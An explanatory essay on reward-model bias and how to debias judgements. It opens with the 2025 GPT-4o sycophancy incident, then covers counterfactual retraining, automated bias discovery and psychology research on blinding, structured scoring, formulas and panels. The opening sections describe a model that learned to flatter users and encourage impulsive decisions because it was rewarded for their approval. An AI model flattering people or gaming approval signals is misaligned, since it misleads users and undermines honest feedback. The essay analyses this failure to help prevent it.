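On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and started restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes why the company thought an update had made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

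Giving users' feedback more weight can make a flattering answer beat an honest one, even if the scores from each signal stay the same. Suppose the main signal gives the honest answer 8 and the flattering one 6, while users' feedback gives them 6 and 9. If feedback counts for half as much as the main signal, the honest answer wins by 11 to 10.5. If both count equally, the flattering answer wins by 15 to 14.

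OpenAI's tests before the release did not catch the problem. The company had no test specifically for sycophancy, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

Like the new training signal, the trial relied partly on users' immediate approval, which flattery could raise. The expert testers were judging something else, which may be why they noticed a problem that the trial didn't reveal.

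OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This assumes that a thumbs-up is a momentary reaction that users might not stand by later. That is plausible, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that it asked the same users to reconsider their ratings. The clearest rejection of the flattery came from OpenAI itself, whose published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. Fortune (2025) quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was concerned that the company had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones OpenAI intended. Long-term satisfaction could also mislead, because someone who has enjoyed months of flattery may be as sure of its value as the infatuated mother is of her crush.

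OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that several changes had probably combined to cause the problem. The case therefore can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up data.

### Training on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the five features' influence with more training. For jargon, the procedure was roughly as follows.

1. Find comparisons in the original data where neither the winning nor the losing answer contains jargon.
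2. Have a language model rewrite the losing answer to add jargon, keeping the rest as similar as possible.
3. Add a new comparison in which the original winner beats the rewritten loser.
4. Mix in ordinary comparisons, so that the new data do not look too different from normal use, and train the reward model further.

If the rewrite works as intended, the new answer differs only in its jargon from the answer that lost the original comparison. A reward model that gives extra points for jargon will tend to get the new comparison wrong, and training will reduce those points.

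Average miscalibration fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
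| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The training made the models agree less with people about flattery and lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the original models favoured lists only as much as people did, and favoured flattery less than people did.

The design makes overcorrection likely, because the added feature always appears in the losing answer. Suppose a reward model that detects only lists learns from 1,000 comparisons in which the list wins 655 times. Adding 310 comparisons in which the list loses would lower its win rate to 50 percent, so the model would give lists no extra points. Adding 1,000 would lower the win rate to about 33 percent, and the model would deduct 0.72 points for a list. A developer who wanted the model to ignore lists could instead add them to winning and losing answers equally often.

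Other methods avoid retraining the whole reward model. Fein and colleagues adjust its internal workings using a small amount of labelled data, but they found that this simple correction does not work well for some biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for features such as the number of characters or paragraphs while the reward model is in use. In each case, somebody first has to identify the feature. People won't write the pairs needed to correct a reward model's bias towards polished language unless they suspect that the bias exists.

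### Finding features nobody has named

Researchers have begun to automate this search. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a program that proposes explanations for a reward model's preferences and discards those that fail a counterfactual check. From 50 pairs of answers, the program identified six features that the reward model seemed to favour, including redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. The researchers then used such features to create new training data. All three reward models they retrained did better on two tests of bias and largely kept their general ability.

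*UNMASK* (2026) instead looks for suspicious patterns in the data. Its program searched RewardBench2, a collection of human preferences, without a list of known biases. It found that length and formatting were often associated with the answers people had rejected, and that the preferred answers to maths questions tended to open like a lesson. A reward model could learn these patterns from the data, but the researchers did not check whether any particular model had.

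Neither program can settle whether a feature is irrelevant. In the safety questions, *UNMASK* found that apologetic refusals predicted people's preferences perfectly whenever they appeared. If someone had asked for help with a crime, refusing may have been the right answer and the apology unimportant. *RewardExplainer* flagged a preference for answers that quantified their uncertainty, such as a 70 percent chance of rain. This preference is a fault only if the reward model scores answers with percentages higher regardless of their accuracy, and a developer would have to compare the forecasts with the weather to find out.

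## Procedures that keep unendorsed factors out

Developers can retrain a reward model on pairs of answers that differ in one feature, but the mother can't be retrained that way, so to keep her crush out of her ratings she has to change how she rates. The simplest change is to correct her own scores. She can also arrange not to see who runs a club, score each part of a plan before judging the whole, use a formula to calculate the total, or bring in other judges. The later methods in this list depend less on how well she understands her own judgements and more on whether other people and their records are reliable.

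### Correcting a rating by hand

In *Mental Contamination and Mental Correction* (1994), Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke described four conditions for self-correction. A person has to notice that something unwanted has affected her judgement, want to undo the effect, know its direction and size, and have enough control over her response to adjust it. The mother in the parable fails the first condition because she does not know about her crush. After a friend points it out, she may meet the second, but she cannot know from the remark alone whether to take off 1 point or 3.

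Few people seem to look for this kind of bias. PsyPost's *People readily spot gender and race bias but often overlook discrimination* reports experiments in which people often failed to notice that a set of outcomes favoured attractive people. They thought much worse of those outcomes once the researchers pointed out the pattern.

People who notice an influence on their judgement do not always correct for it well. Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes Wilson and Brekke's 1994 survey of experiments in which researchers warned people about a biasing influence. Some warnings removed the bias, while others led people to correct too little, too much or not at all. For example, people who had recently been prompted to think of kindness tended to rate a stranger as kinder than usual, but those who realised why kindness was on their minds often rated the stranger as less kind than usual. Researchers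 have since had trouble reproducing some classic experiments of this type, so the example is weaker evidence now than it was when the survey appeared.

Econlib suggests that economists would be more inclined to see a mix of overcorrection and undercorrection as a sign of rationality. But suppose a crush adds 2 points to a mother's rating of the club, and half of all mothers with such a crush subtract nothing while the other half subtract 4. Their average correction is right, but each of them misjudges the club by 2 points.

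Duane Wegener and Richard Petty argued in 1995 that people correct for the bias they think they have, regardless of their actual bias. In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment* (1998), Petty, Wegener and White tested this with a proposal from someone the audience liked or disliked, which is close to the mother's situation. Students at Ohio State University read a speech in favour of compulsory final exams. The speaker had worked at the University of Michigan, a rival, and in an interview he either praised Ohio State's students or called them less mature than Michigan's.

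In the first experiment, with 120 students, those who got no warning were somewhat more favourable to the exams when they liked the speaker. The researchers warned the others not to let their opinion of him affect their ratings, and in that group the difference disappeared and even reversed slightly. The warning did not make students better at telling strong arguments from weak ones, which suggests that correcting for a bias is a separate task from thinking carefully about a proposal.

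The second experiment used only strong arguments. Some students believed that the exams would start the following year, so they had reason to read closely. Without a warning, the speaker's manner made almost no difference to them. When the researchers warned such students about their feelings, the students corrected for those feelings anyway, and the unpleasant speaker became more persuasive than the pleasant one. The experiment had only 56 students in eight groups, so larger studies need to confirm this result. If it is right, a mother who had judged the club fairly could bias her judgement by trying to correct it.

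Midway through the second experiment, Michigan's football team beat a previously undefeated Ohio State, which provided some accidental evidence about motivation. Petty and colleagues analysed the later sessions separately and found that the warning no longer had any effect. Students in those sessions reported making less effort to ignore their feelings about the speaker, perhaps because they now considered the feelings justified. The infatuated mother, who thinks her crush is an excellent guide to homework, would presumably ignore a warning too.

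Information can distort a judgement even after it has been explicitly retracted. *Overcorrection* describes an experiment in which two job candidates each had two positive letters of recommendation. One also had a negative letter, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants preferred that candidate, although the relevant information about the two was the same. So if the mother hears a nasty rumour about the library and then learns that it was about a different library, she may rate hers too highly.

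### Warnings, plans and rules

Several large experiments on attractiveness have used the same task, in which participants select members for an imaginary honour society from 64 applicants. Each application shows two grade averages, an interview score, the quality of the applicant's recommendation letters, and a photograph. On a common scale, the four qualifications add up to 14 for half the applicants and 13 for the rest. Attractive faces appear equally often in both halves, so the researchers know which decisions are mistakes and whom those mistakes favour.

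A selector can become fairer by spreading her mistakes more evenly between groups or by making fewer of them. Suppose she makes 20 mistakes, of which 12 favour attractive applicants and 8 favour the others, giving attractive applicants a net advantage of 4. Splitting the 20 mistakes evenly would remove that advantage, while halving their number in the same proportion would reduce it to 2.

Axt, Yang and Deshpande (2022), in *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination*, tested six remedies on 6,292 people. Two worked in both studies, though the effects were small. Participants who rehearsed an if-then plan to ignore faces favoured attractive applicants less, and those who had to wait four seconds before each decision made fewer mistakes. A lesson on confirmation bias, a warning that the researchers would check for errors, and a charity donation for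 accurate work made no reliable difference.

Writing down the criteria in advance did not help either, which seems to conflict with Uhlmann and Cohen's experiment on choosing a police chief. The results may differ because their participants could argue about whether education or street experience mattered more, while the honour society's selectors had four obviously relevant numbers and little room to change the criteria. The mother's choice is more like the choice of police chief, because she could always decide that confidence matters.

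People are also bad at guessing which remedies will work. Axt and colleagues described all six remedies to 902 other participants, and fewer than 1 percent picked the two effective ones. Participants most favoured committing to criteria in advance, while the delay came close to last. If the mother chose her own remedy, she might feel she had dealt with the problem and still rate the club at 17.

In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) invited researchers to submit remedies for the same task. They tested the 30 they received on more than 20,000 people in all. The rules barred remedies from mentioning attractiveness. Appealing to morality, telling people about their blindness to their own biases, and requiring them to justify a decision afterwards had no reliable effect.

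The most effective remedies mostly told people which information to look at and how to use it. In the second round, selectors who received a ready-made rule made the right decision 80.3 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for the control group. Their tendency to be more lenient with attractive applicants also nearly disappeared. None of the three exercises in which people worked out their own criteria raised accuracy in that round.

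The ban on naming attractiveness probably made the contest harder than the mother's problem. *Understanding Mechanisms Behind Discrimination Using Diffusion Decision Modeling* found that selectors who learned about the tendency to favour attractive people made just as many mistakes but distributed them more fairly. The benefits of some remedies may also last a little while. *A longitudinal test of the effectiveness of four interventions to reduce discrimination* found that four remedies still reduced some part of the bias two to four days later.

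These studies suggest that the mother should replace "be fair" with a specific plan, such as "if I catch myself thinking about who runs a club, I will look at its homework hours". But the selectors were judging photographs of strangers, so the plan might work much less well against a crush that has grown over a year. Kenyon and Beaulac (2014), in *Critical Thinking Education and Debiasing*, doubt that teaching people to correct their own biases is very effective, and recommend considering a broader range of strategies, such as keeping irrelevant information away from the evaluator.

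### Hiding the teacher

Someone who never learns a fact doesn't have to work out how much it has influenced her. The National Commission on Forensic Science, an American advisory body, said that analysts should rely only on information relevant to their task, and that laboratories should take steps to keep other information from them. It also wanted official standards to specify which information was relevant to common tasks, so that analysts would not have to decide this case by case.

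The best-known evidence for blinding comes from American orchestras, many of which began holding auditions behind a screen from the 1970s on. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse studied their records in *Orchestrating Impartiality* (2000). In the simple averages, women did worse behind a screen, perhaps because screens encouraged less accomplished women to apply. Goldin and Rouse therefore compared how the same musicians did with and without a screen, and estimated that it raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by half.

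The study later became a standard argument for blind hiring, but its evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 2019 critics including the statistician Andrew Gelman pointed out that many of the estimates were too uncertain to support the famous claims. Goldin and Rouse had themselves acknowledged large standard errors and a persistent effect in the opposite direction in the semi-final rounds. Their results are compatible with either a substantial benefit to women or a much smaller one.

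It matters who hides the irrelevant information. One remedy in the contest that Roy and colleagues ran had participants read about the orchestras and then invited them to cover irrelevant information with a hand. It had no measurable effect, but the researchers did not check whether people followed the instructions, and many may not have. A mother who has promised not to look at the staff page of a brochure might not keep her promise either, so it would be better for a friend to tear the page out.

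Two later trials found that hiding names did not help the groups it was meant to help. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (2015), by Luc Behaghel, Bruno Crépon and Thomas Le Barbanchon, reports that employers in France who had agreed to receive anonymous applications became less likely to interview applicants from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods. Employers who volunteered may already have been well disposed towards such applicants. They may also have been more forgiving of a gap in someone's work history when they could see what might explain it, which anonymity prevented.

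The Australian government's behavioural economics team published a similar result in *Going Blind to See More Clearly* (2017). It asked more than 2,000 public servants to shortlist imaginary applicants, with names either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the names were 2.9 percent more likely to shortlist women and 3.2 percent less likely to shortlist men, so hiding the names would have reduced the number of women on the list.

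Blinding can only prevent hidden information from affecting a decision, and it did so in both trials. Whether this was an improvement depends on why the evaluators had used the information. A public servant who favoured women unintentionally might welcome the correction, but one who favoured them deliberately, as a matter of policy, would say that blinding had removed an endorsed factor.

The French explanation about gaps points to the main drawback of blinding, which is that a hidden fact may help to interpret the visible ones. Suppose the mother sees only the club's timetable, and clubs with similar timetables usually deserve a 6 for work and an 8 for behaviour, so she gives it 14. The club really deserves 15, because the gym teacher's patience makes boys work harder than the timetable suggests. Blinding has removed 2 points of corruption and 1 point that the club deserved. She still correctly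 chooses the library. But the embarrassed mother, whose club deserved its 17, would also give it 14 and would choose the wrong plan.

The mother can reduce this drawback by asking for the facts that make the teacher relevant without asking who he is. A record of how many boys finished their homework last term would reflect his patience but not his looks. Another approach is to reveal information in stages, which forensic scientists call sequential unmasking. She would write down a score for the timetable, then learn who runs the club and write down a second score. If the score rises from 14 to 17, she can see the 3-point increase and has to explain it, though she may not do so honestly.

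Blinding is also easiest when the mother doesn't know the people involved, which is when she needs it least. She has no crush on anyone in brochures from schools she has never visited. But at her son's school, the words "sports hall, Tuesdays" would tell her who runs the club, even with the name removed.

### Scoring the parts first

In *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019), Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony recommend what they call the mediating assessments protocol. The people making a decision first agree on a short list of things that matter to it. They assess each of these on the evidence and independently of the others, ideally with different people responsible for different items. They discuss the decision as a whole, and may use their intuition, only after completing all the assessments.

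Much of the inspiration came from Kahneman's work for the Israeli army in the 1950s, which he describes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The army's interviewers had been forming a general impression of each recruit, which barely predicted how he would perform. Kahneman had them ask factual questions about six traits and score each trait before going on to the next. The total predicted performance much better. To placate the interviewers, who disliked working mechanically, he also let them close their eyes at the end, picture the recruit as a soldier, and give an overall score. To his surprise, the intuitive scores they gave after collecting the facts predicted performance as well as the totals did.

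Axt and colleagues cite evidence that structured interviews reduce bias in hiring and promotion, but also a survey in which hiring managers strongly preferred unstructured ones. Separate scores alone are not enough, because Thorndike's officers gave them and still showed the halo effect.

In *Cognitive Bias in the Rubric Evaluation of Student Performance in Standards-Based Grading*, Reibel (2022) found a similar problem among teachers. He gave 219 white educators the same student essay and a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a description of each level of performance. They gave an overall mark from 1 to 4 and said whether the essay had a developed thesis, sufficient evidence and a sophisticated argument. Some believed the student was called Jake and others Jamal, names meant to suggest that he was white or black. Some also read a positive or negative profile of his previous performance.

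| What the educators knew | Average overall mark |
|---|---|
| Called Jake | 2.65 |
| Called Jamal | 2.60 |
| Name but no profile | 2.52 |
| Positive profile | 2.93 |
| Negative profile | 2.43 |

The name made no significant difference, but the profile did, including on some of the separate criteria. Educators who had read a positive profile were more likely than those who had read a negative one to find the same essay sophisticated and its evidence sufficient. The student's earlier work would have been relevant to judging how well he usually wrote, but not to judging how good this essay was.

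We can't conclude from this that the rubric prevented racial bias, because nobody marked the essay without one. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with Jake's odds of a higher mark being anywhere from about a third lower than Jamal's to about 75 percent higher. An earlier study by David Quinn (2020) had a better comparison. Reibel reports that teachers showed no racial bias when they used a rubric with specific criteria, but favoured the white student on a vaguer scale of "grade-level" performance. Together, the two studies suggest that specific criteria may protect against some influences but not all.

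If the mother fixed her criteria before she read the plans, she could not add confidence later to justify favouring the club. She could still give the club's work a 9 when it deserves a 7. It might help to score both plans for work before scoring either for behaviour, since she would then have the library's homework hours in front of her. Roy and colleagues mention an experiment by Bohnet and colleagues (2016) in which gender bias disappeared when people evaluated candidates side by side. The protocol's most useful advice for the mother is probably to give each item to a different person, because someone who assesses only the timetable has no overall impression of the club to protect.

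### Replacing the judge with a formula

A formula can take over the last step, in which the evaluator combines the parts. Robyn Dawes defended very simple formulas in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). In one study he discussed, people used several pieces of information to predict the marks of psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual marks. Formulas that imitated each person's predictions averaged 0.50, and a formula that gave every piece of information equal weight reached 0.60.

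An imitation of a judge beats the judge because it applies her usual policy every time, while she is sometimes tired or distracted.

Whether the crush gets into such a formula depends on the information the formula uses. Suppose a neighbour has a record of the mother's past ratings and the amount of homework in each plan, *H*. Her ratings follow *R* = *H* + *bU*, where *U* is again the amount of the teacher's company and *b* is the strength of its effect. If the neighbour predicts *R* from *H* alone, the formula gives homework a weight of

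1 + *b* × cov(*H*, *U*) / var(*H*),

where cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together, and var is the variance. If the teacher's plans contain no more homework than anyone else's, the covariance is zero and the formula leaves the crush out. If *H* and *U* vary by equal amounts and have a correlation of 0.4, and *b* is 0.5, the weight is 1.2. This is harmless as long as homework is the only criterion, since a larger weight doesn't change the order of the plans. With two criteria, the formula would lean towards the one that tended to go with the teacher. And if the neighbour included "takes place in the gym" as a further criterion, the formula would reproduce much of the crush and apply it with perfect consistency.

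Dawes's formulas used information such as test scores, which did not come from the judges. The mother in the parable already adds two sub-ratings with equal weights, and the result is still 17, because the sub-ratings themselves are corrupted. A formula would help her only if it used things that somebody could count, such as hours of supervised study or the share of boys who finished their homework.

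A formula also ignores anything its designer didn't foresee. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a man who goes to the cinema every week. A formula would predict he will go tonight, but anyone who knew he had just broken his leg would disagree. The mother needs to be able to overrule the formula if she hears the library is closing for repairs. But if she can overrule it whenever a plan seems special, the gym teacher's club will probably seem special. One solution is to let her overrule it only for reasons that she could check and that she would apply to any plan, such as a closure.

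### Asking several judges

Other judges can help with the sub-ratings themselves, as long as they make different mistakes. Suppose *J* parents rate a plan, each rating has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two parents' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average rating then has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*).

If σ is 2 points and the errors are unrelated, averaging over four parents reduces the typical error to 1 point. If ρ is 0.5, four parents reduce it only to 1.58, and a hundred to 1.42. Adding more parents can't bring it below 1.41, because they all share part of the error.

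A crush on the same man can lead several judges to make the same error. Suppose five parents rate the club, and each would give it 15 without a crush and 17 with one. If two of them have a crush, the average is 15.8 and the library wins with 16. If three do, the average is 16.2 and the club wins. The median, or middle rating, picks the same winner as the average in both cases, but one extreme rating affects it less. If only one parent has a crush and gives the club 20 while the other four give it 15, the average is 16, which ties with the library, but the median is still 15.

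Parents also have to write down their ratings before they talk to each other. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues, people who saw one another's estimates of facts such as crime figures gave more similar answers, but the group did not become more accurate. If the mother praises the club first, the other parents may adopt her opinion, and their agreement will make her more confident than she should be.

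The best judges of the club may be hard to find. Parents who have never met the gym teacher have no crush on him, but they do not know how patient he is. Parents who have often watched him work do know, but some of them may have a crush on him too. The mother could ask someone who knows him well and is unlikely to be attracted to him, such as the deputy head or his sister, although his sister would have her own bias.

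The procedures protect against different errors, so the mother has reason to combine them.

| Procedure | What it removes | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction | Influences whose size she knows | Attention | She misses the influence or misjudges its size |
| Blinding | The effect of whatever she can't see | Relevant information that is hidden too | Other clues reveal what is missing |
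| Separate scoring | Shifting criteria and some halo effects | Time and fact-finding | Her general impression colours each part |
| Formula | Inconsistency and last-minute adjustments | Facts that its designer didn't foresee | Its inputs are corrupted |
| Panel | Errors that the judges do not share | Several people's time | The judges share a bias or confer first |

### The mother's two plans again

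In the original example, the mother gave the club 17 and the library 16, although the club deserved only 15. Suppose a friend has told her about the crush, and she wants to choose properly between the same two plans. She could proceed as follows.

1. Before looking at either plan again, she writes down her question: how hard will he work, and how well will he behave? She gives the two parts equal weight.
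2. Her friend copies out the facts about each plan without naming any staff. The facts include the hours of supervised study, the number of boys for each adult, and how many boys finished their homework last term.
3. The mother, her friend and a cousin score both plans for work, then both for behaviour, without discussing them. The friend and the cousin have never met the gym teacher.
4. They take the middle score for each part and add the two.
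5. The mother then imagines a different teacher and checks whether her own scores would change.

She will recognise the club from its timetable, so leaving out the name won't help her much, but it will help the cousin, who might otherwise look the man up. The scores might look like this, using invented numbers.

| | Mother | Friend | Cousin | Middle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library: work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
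| Library: behaviour | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| **Library: total** | 16 | 17 | 15 | 16 |
| Club: work | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Club: behaviour | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| **Club: total** | 17 | 14 | 15 | 15 |

The bottom figure in each column is a sum, so the last column adds the middle scores for the two parts. The library wins 16 to 15. The scores for separate parts also show that the mother differs from the others over how hard boys work at the club.

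Last, she applies the counterfactual test to herself. She pictures a plain man running the same club, treating the boys the same way and getting as many of them to finish their homework. She then pictures the gym teacher supervising the library, with nothing else changed. If her score for work falls from 9 to 8 at the club and rises from 8 to 9 at the library, both changes suggest that he affects how she scores a plan for work.

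She should treat the change as a warning to rely on the other judges for that score, not use it to correct her rating. Her imagined score is only a guess at what she would have thought, and Nisbett and Wilson's students were bad at such guesses. In this case the crush added 2 points and she found only 1. If her scores hadn't changed, that would not show that the crush had no effect on them.

The mother might object that she has watched the gym teacher sit with boys who have fallen behind until they finish their work, and that the others have overlooked this. This is a claim about the club, so the friend can ask the school about it without mentioning the teacher's looks. If it is true, and last term's record did not already reflect it, the friend and the cousin may each raise their score for work to 9. The club would then win by 17 to 16, for a reason the mother would endorse.

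If she were choosing among a few hundred brochures instead of two plans, she would also need to limit her search and shrink the highest ratings. For two plans, the exercise takes an evening and can improve her choice by at most 1 point, the margin by which the library is better. That may be worth the effort for a choice that lasts a year, but for a single term she might do better to try the club for a few weeks and count the finished homework.

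The procedure also favours reasons that people can put into words. If the mother's warmth were a response to the teacher's patience, but she could say only that she had a good feeling about the club, her friend would have nothing to check and her good feeling would not affect the middle score. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn could not have explained why he should protect Jim, and a panel from his home town would have outvoted him.
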